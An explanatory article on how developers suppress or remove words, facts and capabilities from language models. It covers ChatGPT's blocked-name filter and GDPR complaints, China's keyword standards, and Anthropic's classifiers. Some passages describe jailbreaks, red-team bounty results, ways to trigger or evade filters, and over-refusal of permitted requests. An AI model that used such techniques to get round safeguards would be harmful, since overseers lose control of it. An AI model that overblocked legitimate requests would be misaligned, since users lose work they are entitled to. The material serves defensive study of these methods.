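# Removing a Word or a Topic from a Language Model: Keyword Filters and More Precise Methods

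## How a language model produces words, and where its behaviour can be changed

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers often want to remove something from a model, such as a word it overuses, a false claim about a living person, or its knowledge of how to make a weapon. Deleting a word from a document is easy because a search finds every place where it occurs. A language model consists of billions of numbers and can't be searched this way. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) contrasts models with databases for this reason. An engineer can find and delete one entry in a database, but nobody has a clean way to find and delete one piece of information among a model's numbers. The other methods available to developers depend on how the model works.

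### From text to the next word

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English, most tokens correspond roughly to words, but Jurafsky and Martin (2026) note in *Speech and Language Processing* that a token often includes a neighbouring space and that a capital letter can make a different token. Words in other languages are split into more pieces. The German title of one of Einstein's papers, for example, has 12 words and 27 tokens. A word may therefore have several entries in a model's vocabulary, or it may have none and be represented only by pieces it shares with other words.

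When a user types a question into a chat window, the software places the developer's standing instructions, called the system prompt, in front of the question. It then splits the whole text into tokens and replaces each token with a list of perhaps 768 or 1,024 numbers. These lists pass through the layers of a neural network, which transform them using the weights, a large set of numbers that stays the same from one conversation to the next. The intermediate results, called activations, exist only while the model processes a particular text.

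At the end the network gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit. A function with the name softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

Here $u_i$ is the logit of token $i$, $p_i$ is its probability, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with a vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The software then picks a token. Always picking the most likely one produces generic, repetitive text, so the software usually draws at random according to the probabilities. It can first divide the logits by a number called the temperature to make the draw more or less predictable. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 it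 rises to 0.95. The software adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process until the model produces a special token that marks the end of the answer.

A developer can forbid the token "all" by setting its logit to minus infinity. Its exponential in the formula becomes zero, and its probability is divided among the other three words, which rise to 0.59 for "the", 0.26 for "your" and 0.15 for "that". The model still produces a word, and in a real vocabulary that word may well be a synonym of the forbidden one, or the same word with a capital letter.

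### How training sets the weights

The weights come from training, which has several stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. The penalty for a prediction is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the average penalty. Grammar, arithmetic and the names of authors all help with prediction, so the model learns them all through the same adjustments.

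A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. When an early GPT model was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced another request, to explain gravity to a six-year-old. Supervised fine-tuning corrects this by training the model further on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions paired with suitable responses. Reinforcement learning and related methods then adjust the weights to make responses that earn higher rewards more probable. The reward may come from human or automated judgements of which of two answers is better, or from a mechanical check, such as whether a sum is right or a required keyword appears.

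Actual training runs have more stages than pretraining and fine-tuning. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, lists a midtraining stage and an extension to longer texts between the two. A model can pick up an unwanted word or habit at any stage, so a developer who wants to undo it at the source has to find out which stage introduced it.

### Where a developer can intervene

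Between the raw training text and the answer on a user's screen there are seven places where a developer can step in.

| Point of intervention | What the developer does | Does this change the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Leaves out or rewrites documents before training | Yes, through the training that follows |
| Reward | Changes which responses score well in reinforcement learning | Yes, through the training that follows |
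| Weights | Alters selected weights, or trains the finished model further | Yes |
| Activations | Adds to or alters the activations while the model runs, a technique known as steering | No |
| System prompt | Adds an instruction, such as "never mention X" | No |
| Sampling | Lowers the logits of certain tokens or forbids them | No |
| Filter on the finished text | Blocks text that contains a listed string (a keyword filter), or text that a second trained model assigns to a forbidden category (a classifier) | No |

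Cost and access usually determine which method is used. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, consider retraining from scratch infeasible for models with tens of billions of weights. A company that rents access to someone else's model cannot reach the weights or activations, so it has to use prompts and filters. These are quick to install and easy to remove, but a system prompt works only through the activations, so its effect ends with the conversation. An instruction never to mention a word also puts that word into the text the model is processing.

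### Four kinds of target

A developer may want to remove a string, a stylistic habit, a fact, or a whole subject or capability. A method that works for one of these can be useless for another.

A string is an exact sequence of characters, such as a name. A keyword filter can find every occurrence of a string, as with the few personal names that ChatGPT would not print in late 2024. This is not enough when the developer is concerned about the person rather than the name. Jurafsky and Martin give a sentence that refers to one woman as "Victoria Chen", "CFO of Megabucks Banking", "her" and "the 38-year-old". A filter on her name would let through a libel that used one of the other three instead, and would block harmless sentences about every other Victoria Chen.

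A habit of style is a problem because of how often it appears. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. A single "little goblin" is harmless, so a filter that checks each answer separately has no good basis for deciding when to act. Banning the word "goblin" would also interfere with requests for fairy tales about goblins, and the model could still use gremlins in its metaphors.

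A fact is an association, such as the one between Paris and the capital of France. Forbidding the word "Paris" would ruin answers about French painting without changing that association. Knowledge editing targets the association itself by changing selected weights so that the model states a different fact, but other statements follow from the original fact. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, ask whether a model that has to forget that Paris is the capital of France should also avoid stating that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. They find a request to forget Stephen King similarly vague, since it might cover his life, his books, quotations from them, or discussion of the film versions.

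Subjects and capabilities have the least clear boundaries. A developer who wants a model to stop helping with bombs has to decide whether to block only step-by-step instructions or a good deal of ordinary chemistry as well. Lizzo and Heck mention Botox, which is both a migraine treatment and a possible route to a biological weapon. Editing facts one at a time would do little here, because a model can keep a capability after losing the material that taught it. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model whose developer trained it on worked mathematical solutions without permission and must now make it unlearn them. Unlearning here means training the model further until it loses what the solutions taught. The model might then fail every question in that collection and still solve other hard problems with the skill it gained there.

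### Suppression and removal

Suppression keeps something out of the output but leaves the model able to produce it. Removal changes the model so that it no longer has the knowledge or the tendency. Filters, sampling rules and system prompts can only suppress, because they leave the weights unchanged. Methods that change the weights may also only suppress, and the evidence so far suggests that they usually do.

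Much of that evidence concerns gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training in reverse so that the model gets worse at predicting the examples it should lose. In their survey *SoK*, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) report that models trained this way failed on full questions from the forbidden set but could answer correctly when given only part of a question. In another experiment, researchers recovered 54% of the supposedly lost knowledge by automatically searching for strings to append to the prompt. Ren and colleagues conclude that the training mostly teaches a model to detect the forbidden material and answer badly when it is present. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) reports something similar for image classifiers. Its experiments located internal features specific to one class of image and reactivated them by steering, which restored much of the lost information for most of the 12 unlearning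 methods tested. Image classifiers are much simpler than language models, so this is supporting evidence at best.

A strict standard for removal does exist. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for it. Let $D$ be the training data and $F$ the forget set, the examples that the model should lose. The model after treatment, $\Theta'$, must be close to a model that somebody trained from scratch without $F$:

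$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\ \mathcal{L}(\Theta_{D \setminus F})\big) \le \tau$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is the distribution of models that the procedure could produce, given the randomness in training, and $\tau$ is a tolerance that the developer sets. The standard suits privacy and copyright claims, where someone can identify the documents at issue. It is poorly suited to removing a dangerous subject, because nobody can list every page from which a model learned its chemistry. Meeting the standard also doesn't guarantee anything about the model's output. Bogen and colleagues cite CommonCanvas, an image model whose training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. The data still included some personal photographs that showed the character, and the model could still generate him.

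Suppression is enough for many purposes. Ren and colleagues argue that a commercial service may need only a model that does not reproduce the target in normal use, while a legal duty to delete data may require more. The difference between suppression and removal also matters when a developer publishes the weights, since anyone can then discard the filter and retrain the model.

Any of these methods can be judged by whether it catches all forms of the target, what else it changes, and whether the target comes back. A test that covers only one of these can mislead. A model that refuses every request would get a perfect score for forgetting, so researchers also measure performance on a retain set, the examples on which the model should stay the same. One of the most common side effects is overblocking, which means refusing or blocking harmless text because it resembles the target. To check that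 a method catches all forms of the target, researchers need to test paraphrases and other languages. Lizzo and Heck report that unlearning in one language generally does not carry over to others. To find out whether the target returns, researchers use a relearning test, in which they retrain the model briefly and see how fast the knowledge reappears. Recovery tests can also overstate how much knowledge remains. Some attacks that tamper directly with the numbers a model receives can make it produce text it never learned, so a fair test needs a comparison with material that was never in the model.

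In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) count a removal as successful only if the target's remaining influence is low for every route, attack and later time tested. They also require that the model stay useful and that its other behaviour change little.

### Why precise change is hard

Researchers offer several explanations for why methods rarely meet all these demands at once. The simplest is that the same idea can be worded in many ways. A single sentence can refer to Victoria Chen in four ways, and translations and misspellings add more. If this were the only problem, a tool that worked on meaning instead of strings would solve it.

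Knowledge also seems to be spread over many weights. Pretraining adjusts all of them at every step, and Ren and colleagues describe the resulting knowledge as entangled across millions or billions of weights. They cite an experiment in which unlearning worked equally well whether researchers changed weights they had linked to the target or weights picked at random. However, Xu and colleagues describe a method, PISCES, that edits only the directions in the weights that correspond to a concept. In tests on the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, it preserved other knowledge better than rival methods did and made the removed concept harder to relearn. PISCES depends on finding internal features that isolate the concept, and such features may not exist for some concepts.

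Finally, a model uses the same weights for many ideas, so a change aimed at one can damage others. Ren and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to forget about theft and also loses related material, such as bomb-making. Shared weights are a plausible cause, but some collateral damage has a simpler one. Gradient ascent on the sentence "The author of Watermelon on the Moon was born in 1988" makes every token in it less likely, including "the author of" and "was born in", which the model uses in thousands of other sentences. Newer methods target only the tokens that matter. That should prevent the damage to ordinary phrases, but it will not separate two subjects that depend on the same weights.

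## ChatGPT's blocked names

In March 2023, ChatGPT falsely linked Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, to bribery, and Hood threatened to sue OpenAI for defamation. About a month later, a reader of the technology blog Techdirt noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-response whenever it reached Hood's name, as editor Mike Masnick recalls in *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names*. OpenAI had put a keyword filter between the model and the user, and hardly anyone mentioned it for a year and a half.

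Over the weekend of 30 November 2024, users found that ChatGPT could not write "David Mayer". According to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024), an answer would begin to appear, then vanish and be replaced by the error message "I'm unable to produce a response." Users soon found five more names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Turley and Zittrain are American law professors, and Scorza is an Italian data protection regulator. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reports that by the following Tuesday ChatGPT could write "David Mayer" again, but the other five names still produced the error.

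### Where the filter sat

OpenAI has not published the filter, but users' experiments show fairly clearly that it looked for an exact string. IFLScience found that ChatGPT would repeat "David Meyer" and other spellings. Zittrain notes in an Atlantic essay, reprinted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Possibilities & Perils in the Digital Space* (2025), that his own name was not blocked if it included his middle initial.

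The filter checked what the model wrote. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* describes a prompt that asked ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left. The prompt doesn't contain the blocked name, but the error still appeared, presumably because the model reversed the letters and began to write the name. 404 Media also found that typing a blocked name anywhere in a prompt ended the chat. The tests don't show whether OpenAI checked prompts separately or the model simply repeated the name in its reply.

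Replies stopped mid-sentence and sometimes mid-word. Zittrain saw one reply stop slightly before his name and another a couple of syllables into it. The timing could easily vary like this if one program generates the text while another checks it. ChatGPT displays an answer while the model is still generating it. Zittrain relays the plausible explanation that the check runs at the same time because most answers are harmless and holding every one back until a check had finished would slow the service down.

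Other explanations fit the evidence less well. If OpenAI had blocked the tokens in "Mayer" during sampling, the model would have continued with a different word. An instruction in the system prompt would more likely have produced polite refusals with varied wording. Some users suspected a glitch token, a vocabulary entry that a model handles erratically because it was rare in the training text. A glitch token should cause trouble wherever the same model runs, but the names caused none in OpenAI's API, which other companies' software uses to access the models. Simon Willison's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* says that the problem affected only the consumer ChatGPT apps. The Express Tribune's *Bizarre ChatGPT bug prevents its from mentioning the word ‘David Mayer’* reports that a user, Marcel Samyn, got the model to produce the name through the API.

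The block therefore only suppressed the name, and the model could write "David Mayer" all along. After OpenAI lifted the block, Entrepreneur asked ChatGPT about the name, and it replied that the name was relatively common and could refer to several people.

### What OpenAI has confirmed

OpenAI first said that ChatGPT may withhold information about people to protect their privacy, and later added that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake. Its spokesman Metin Parlak would not comment on individual cases, according to a New York Times article archived by the AI Incident Database.

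OpenAI told Zittrain that the filter was a patch from early 2023 and covered a tiny number of names. It had added names either because of privacy requests or because the model persistently generated false information about someone, and it planned to build a more refined method. Zittrain had never complained. Around 2023, somebody at OpenAI had spot-checked ChatGPT's answers about a few professors and found the ones about Zittrain bad enough to add his name to the filter.

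Before that essay appeared, two journalists had publicly disagreed about how much anyone knew. Benj Edwards of Ars Technica wrote that "we know why" certain names stopped ChatGPT. Masnick called that claim false because he thought Edwards was only speculating, like everyone else. Edwards replied in the comments under Masnick's article that the names were in a hard-coded filter meant to stop ChatGPT from inventing false information about people. He said the filter dated from April 2023, after Hood had reached a settlement with OpenAI. He added that OpenAI read his articles and had not disputed this explanation.

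OpenAI's silence is weak evidence, but its later account to Zittrain supports Edwards on both the date and the purpose. Masnick is more convincing on the individual names. Scorza had publicised a request to OpenAI under European privacy law, which probably explains the block on his name. Nobody has explained why David Faber's name was blocked. People suggested two men who might be the blocked David Mayer. One is the film producer David Mayer de Rothschild, who told the Guardian that he had made no request. The other is a theatre historian. Deccan Herald's *Explained* reports that a Chechen rebel on a terror watch list had used the historian's name as an alias. OpenAI has not linked either man to the block.

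Masnick's theory was that blocking a name is the cheapest way to end a threat of legal action. That fits Hood's case but not Zittrain's, and probably not Turley's. ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment allegation against Turley and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist, but he told 404 Media that he had filed no lawsuit and that OpenAI had never contacted him.

### Namesakes and other bystanders

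String matching has caused this sort of trouble for decades. In April 1996 the internet provider AOL ran a profanity filter that stopped people in the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts, because the town's name contains an obscene word. Such errors have been called the Scunthorpe problem ever since. Filters that replace words instead of blocking them make the same mistake more visibly. In 2008 a news site's software changed "gay" to "homosexual", so a story about the sprinter Tyson Gay called him "Tyson Homosexual". Engineers can avoid some of these errors by matching only whole words or by keeping a list of exceptions, such as town names.

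Neither remedy would have helped with "David Mayer", because the filter matched exactly the string on its list and many people share that name. A closer parallel occurred in China in 2011, when search engines blocked the surname of the former leader Jiang Zemin after rumours that he had died. Searches for the Yangtze failed too, because the surname and a word for "river" share a character. Reuben Binns, a professor of computing at Oxford, told The Wall Street Journal that data protection needs some way to make shared names unique. In a database, an engineer could add a date of birth or an address. In running text, a program would have to work out from the context which David Mayer was meant, and a keyword filter does not use context.

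The blocks caused problems for people who had nothing to do with any complaint. Futurism's *Blame John Mayer* mentions a user who changed their name to David Mayer in ChatGPT's settings, and ChatGPT would not acknowledge the new name. A teacher who asked ChatGPT to sort a class list that included a David Faber would have lost the conversation. So would someone who asked for a summary of a web page quoting Jonathan Turley, as soon as the summary reached his name.

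Anyone who knew one of the names could also trigger the block on purpose. TechRound reports that researchers had embedded blocked names in hard-to-read text within images. A user who uploaded such an image could see the chat fail for no visible reason. Similarly, a website owner could have put a blocked name in small print to make the page harder for ChatGPT to process. Georg Zoeller (2024), in *The Curious Case of David Mayer, the man ChatGPT cannot name*, warned as early as 1 December that others could weaponise the filter. The filter was useful to attackers because it let them end other people's conversations. Printing a blank in place of the name would have overblocked just as many namesakes, but the conversations could have continued.

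The filter did not serve the listed people especially well either. When Zittrain asked who had founded the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard, ChatGPT named two of his colleagues and left him out. When he pressed further, it began another answer and then stopped. The filter would not have blocked a false accusation that included his middle initial, or any false accusation in a product built on the API.

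Zittrain objects mainly to the secrecy. He argues that developers should disclose interventions like this one because they can involve social and moral judgements as well as technical ones. As an example, he points to Lumen, a public database at his centre that records legal demands to remove results from Google Search. Attackers could have learned which strings to use from a published list of the names, though Zittrain thinks safeguards could deal with this. The last published tests of the five remaining names seem to date from December 2024, so it is unclear whether any of them still ends a conversation in 2026.

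### A wrong date of birth

Blocking a name is a crude response to a complaint about one false statement. A complaint in Europe about a date of birth raised the question of whether OpenAI could do anything more precise.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, requires personal data to be accurate (Article 5). It also gives people the right to see the data a company holds about them (Article 15), to have errors corrected (Article 16) and, in some circumstances, to have data erased (Article 17). On 29 April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority on behalf of an unnamed public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. Max Schrems, the group's founder, told Fortune (2024) that he was that public figure.

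According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date, saying this was not technically possible. It could filter answers to prompts that contained his name, but this would also block all other information about him. OpenAI also argued that such a block would restrict the public's right to be informed.

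Whether OpenAI was right depends on what a filter would have to detect. Suppose, for illustration, that the false date was 4 March 1985.

| Rule | Harmless text it would block | False statements it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Block the date | Every other event and birthday on that day | "4/3/85", or "he is 39" in an answer from April 2024 |
| Block the date if his name is in the same answer | Answers that also mention someone really born that day | The same, and answers that call him only "the founder of noyb" |
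| Block the date if "born" and his name stand close to it | Very little | Other wordings, and any other wrong date |
| Block every date of birth for him except the right one | None, if the program judges correctly | None, if the program judges correctly |

Only the bottom rule does what Schrems wanted, and it requires more than string matching. A program would have to establish that a sentence is about this particular Max Schrems, that it states or implies when he was born, and that the date is wrong. To check the date, OpenAI would have to store his real date of birth, which is also personal data.

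OpenAI's claim is therefore correct if it means that a keyword filter cannot catch every version of the false date without blocking anything else, but it is too strong as a general claim about filters. The rule that looks for "born" near the name is easy to write and would catch the most common wording. A classifier, such as those Anthropic uses to screen for dangerous chemistry, could catch other wordings too. Knowledge editing is another option, though it has its own side effects. The main obstacle may be cost, because a company with hundreds of millions of users could face a great many such requests, each needing its own rule and tests.

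The appeal to the public's right to be informed has some merit, because people have legitimate reasons to ask about a well-known campaigner. But it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own conduct, since by April 2024 the company had already imposed the same kind of block on a mayor, Hood, and on a prominent academic, Zittrain, who had not asked for it.

noyb's reply is that inability is no defence. "The technology has to follow the legal requirements, not the other way around," argued its lawyer Maartje de Graaf. If a system cannot produce accurate results about people, in her view, companies may not use it to generate data about them. Taken literally, this would stop chatbots from answering most questions about named individuals, which is a far larger block than six names. Masnick takes nearly the opposite position. He thinks that a right to deletion makes little sense for a model that isn't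 a database, and that responsibility for a false statement should lie with the person who publishes it without checking.

In May 2024, a taskforce of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, found that OpenAI's warnings to ChatGPT users were helpful but did not satisfy the accuracy principle, according to Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024). The taskforce also noted that OpenAI suggested erasure to people when correction was not feasible, according to Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*. If erasure means a name filter, someone who asks OpenAI to correct one date may find that ChatGPT no longer mentions them at all.

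The French authority, the CNIL, takes technical difficulty into account. Its *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* applies these rights to models as well as to training data, unless the model counts as anonymous, but calls for "realistic and proportionate solutions". Where retraining would be disproportionate, PPC Land reports, the CNIL expects robust filters or other measures on the output, so a company must still do something for the complainant. The CNIL prefers general rules against generating personal data to blacklists of the people who complained. One such rule might allow a chatbot to give a date of birth only if it has found one in a reliable source. That would have prevented the wrong date for Schrems without hiding information about his career, and it would have protected people who never complained.

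### The Holmen complaint

A more serious falsehood led to another complaint. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, from Trondheim in Norway, asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, tried to murder a third, and been sentenced to 21 years (Fortune, 2025). On 20 March 2025 noyb complained to the Norwegian data protection authority and asked it to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model.

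By then, OpenAI had updated ChatGPT to search the web for information, and it no longer described Holmen as a murderer. According to Dawn (2025), noyb maintained that the false information was still in the system. This is plausible in one respect, because searching the web does not change the model's weights. Whatever made the story likely would therefore remain, at least until OpenAI replaced the model.

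It is less certain that the weights ever contained a story about Holmen. A model asked about an obscure person can make up a plausible answer, and it may invent a different life story each time. The wrong birthday came up repeatedly, which suggests a stable association, but the evidence for the murder story is weaker. The Decoder points out that noyb released a single screenshot without the rest of the conversation, in which Holmen had earlier asked about his brother. noyb said the answer could be reproduced from other accounts but shared no evidence. The Decoder could not reproduce the claim with ChatGPT or four other chatbots.

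Someone with access to the original model could test whether it linked the name to the murders by turning off web search, asking the same question in a few hundred new conversations and counting the answers. If the murders kept coming up, OpenAI would have a specific association to remove. If the story was different each time, removing this one would achieve little, and OpenAI would need to fix the model's tendency to answer when it has no information.

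Both complaints went to Ireland's Data Protection Commission because OpenAI has its main European establishment there. The Austrian authority first tried to settle the complaint about the date of birth. OpenAI answered Schrems's access request in June 2024, but noyb considered the reply incomplete. The last entry in noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, is from January 2025, when the Irish commission passed the complaint to a complaint-handling unit. The case was still pending at the end of that year. By June 2025 the Irish commission had also taken the lead on Holmen's complaint, which noyb still listed as pending in late 2026.

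## Anthropic's classifiers: filtering by meaning instead of by word

ChatGPT's list of blocked names had only a few entries. Chinese standards for chatbots call for a list of at least 10,000 keywords, together with classifiers that identify what a text is about. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses classifiers to keep information about weapons from its users.

### China's keyword libraries

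The minimum of 10,000 appears in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) by TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. Companies assess their chatbots against this document when they register them with the authorities. Its successor, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), took effect on 1 November 2025 and keeps the same minimum.

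Both documents divide forbidden content into 31 risks, and the keyword library has to cover 17 of them. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", which range from inciting subversion to promoting pornography, and each needs at least 200 keywords. The other nine are kinds of discrimination, and each needs at least 100. These minimums add up to 2,500 keywords, so a company can choose most of its list. It should update the list at least once a week.

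TC260 says companies "should" meet the number, so it is not a strict legal duty, and a company that falls short on such a provision can still pass the overall assessment. The 2025 standard puts the number in an appendix marked "for Reference", and the State Administration for Market Regulation issued the whole standard as a recommendation. The wording is firmer for models that run on a user's own device. Their providers "shall" check the output with keyword libraries or similar technology, presumably because a phone without a connection can't use a classifier on a remote server.

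Companies must also screen users' messages with keywords, classifiers and other means. The classifiers have to cover all 31 risks, including defamation and invasion of privacy, for which neither document sets a keyword quota. A list of words could not identify defamation, because a false accusation can use the same words as a true report.

To test for both kinds of error, a company prepares at least 500 questions that its chatbot should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, then draws at least 300 at random from each set. The chatbot must refuse at least 95% of the forbidden questions and no more than 5% of the permitted ones. The permitted questions have to cover China's political system, ethnic groups, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender and health. A keyword filter is likely to block too many permitted questions on these subjects, so a company would struggle to pass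 with a long word list alone. However, companies can make the test as easy as they like, because they write the questions themselves and, under the 2024 document, may also run the assessment.

### From written rules to a classifier

Anthropic's system more narrowly targets information that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers already train models to refuse requests for this information, but users can sometimes get around such safeguards with prompting techniques called jailbreaks. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a subject. They reason that a non-expert would need detailed and reliable help with nearly all of the many steps in making a weapon. A jailbreak that works only occasionally would be much less useful to such a person.

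The process starts with a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language. Some rules describe forbidden content, such as how to acquire or purify restricted chemicals. Others describe permitted content, such as high-school chemistry, common medications and the properties of household chemicals. A keyword filter would have trouble separating the two because the same chemical names can appear in both.

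A language model then turns the rules into training examples. This model, which Anthropic has not trained to refuse, writes questions for every category along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model discards any accidental refusals. Automated methods produce more examples by translating and rewording the existing ones and adding simulated jailbreaks. Anthropic also includes harmless text from contractors. It then fine-tunes language models on the labelled examples to create the classifiers. When a new danger appears, Anthropic can edit the rules and generate new examples.

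One classifier reads the user's request, and a second reads the answer while the model is writing it. The output classifier has to estimate, after each token, whether the complete answer will be harmful. Its training minimises this penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}} + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\ p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the complete answer of $T$ tokens is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, and $p$ is the classifier's estimate after the first $T'$ tokens. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}$ grows as the estimate moves away from the correct label. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}$ is the ordinary next-token prediction penalty, which Anthropic keeps with weight $\lambda$ to stabilise training. If the estimate passes a threshold, the software stops the answer. To the user this looks much like ChatGPT's name filter, which also cut replies off in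 the middle, but the decision depends on everything the model has written so far.

### What the 2025 tests found

Anthropic first invited 405 people to attack a prototype by trying to extract answers to ten forbidden questions. It recruited them through HackerOne, a company that organises rewards for finding security flaws, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 took an active part. Sharma and colleagues estimate that they spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. No report matched an unguarded model's detail on more than five questions.

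The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so the company could not have deployed it. One report seemed to contain answers to all ten questions, but the cause was a software error outside the classifier that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had correctly flagged an answer.

Sharma and colleagues compared the parts of the system on a sample of the testers' prompts. Attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no training to refuse and about 14% against one with such training, so the training did very little to stop people who were trying to get around it. Adding the input classifier cut the success rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%.

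A more practical version used smaller models and a longer list of permitted content, and its rules covered only chemical weapons. The guarded model blocked over 95% of automatically generated jailbreak attempts of kinds not in the training data, compared with 14% for the unguarded one. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, about 19 conversations. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

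The evidence for the practical version comes from automated tests, whereas the 3,000 or more hours of human attacks were on the prototype that refused 44% of traffic. The 0.38-point figure also covers only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's broader rules, it wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic. They also saw a more noticeable rise in false alarms on questions about chemistry, so the average understates the problem for chemists.

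### Reading the model's own activations

The 2025 system classified the request and the answer separately, but an answer may look harmless without the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduced an exchange classifier, which evaluates the two together. This made attacks harder but took about 50% more compute.

They recovered the cost by putting a cheap classifier in front of the expensive one. The cheap classifier checks every exchange and passes on the suspicious ones. It can raise many false alarms because they lead only to a closer look. In the final system this first check is a linear probe, a simple formula that calculates a score from activations the guarded model has already computed:

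$$p = \sigma\big(W^\top \psi_t + b\big)$$

$\psi_t$ is a long list of activations from all the model's layers at token $t$. $W$ contains a learned multiplier for each activation, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1. The probe reads the activations without altering them, so it is a filter and not a form of steering. It also takes very little computation. For a model like Google's Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

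Training the probe is difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange, and a harmful exchange may begin with several harmless sentences. A probe that learned to flag every token in a harmful exchange would also flag those sentences. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the penalty most heavily on the tokens that the probe scores highest. They also average the scores over 16 tokens during training, so a single odd word has little effect.

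When the probe's score is high enough, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 checks the exchange, and the system combines the two scores in a weighted average. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so together they do better than either one alone. Between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic.

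The table compares four designs that Anthropic tested. An attack counts as a serious vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Design | Computing cost compared with the older design | Serious vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (the older design) | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
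| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two separate classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe followed by a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final design clearly saves a lot of computation, but it reduces overblocking less than it first appears to. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The evidence on security is weak because so few vulnerabilities were found. At the older design's rate, 198,000 queries would have revealed three or four serious vulnerabilities, so finding one could be partly luck.

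Skilled attackers can still evade classifiers. With considerable effort and automated tools, experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the design with two separate classifiers, though nobody found one for the final system in about 1,736 hours of attempts. Classifiers only suppress dangerous knowledge, so an attacker who gets past them reaches a model that still has all of it.

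### Why most flagged requests are harmless

A false-alarm rate below 1% sounds low, but harmful requests are much rarer than that. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. It therefore flags 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, and the harmful share of everything it flags is

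$$\frac{95}{95 + 0.005 \times 999{,}900} \approx \frac{95}{5{,}095} \approx 1.9\%$$

Even if the classifier caught all 100 harmful requests, still only about 2% of the requests it flagged would be harmful. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.05% would raise that share to about 16%, because the classifier would then flag only 500 harmless requests. This is why Anthropic's work on permitted categories matters so much, and why a single flag is poor evidence that someone means harm.

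Repeated flags are not much better evidence than a single flag, because false alarms are concentrated among certain users. A toxicology student, for example, may cause several in an evening. TC260's document tells companies to take measures such as suspending service when someone enters forbidden material three times in a row or five times in a day. If a company uses a classifier to count these entries, an innocent specialist could reach the limit quickly.

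### Claude Fable 5 and its fallback

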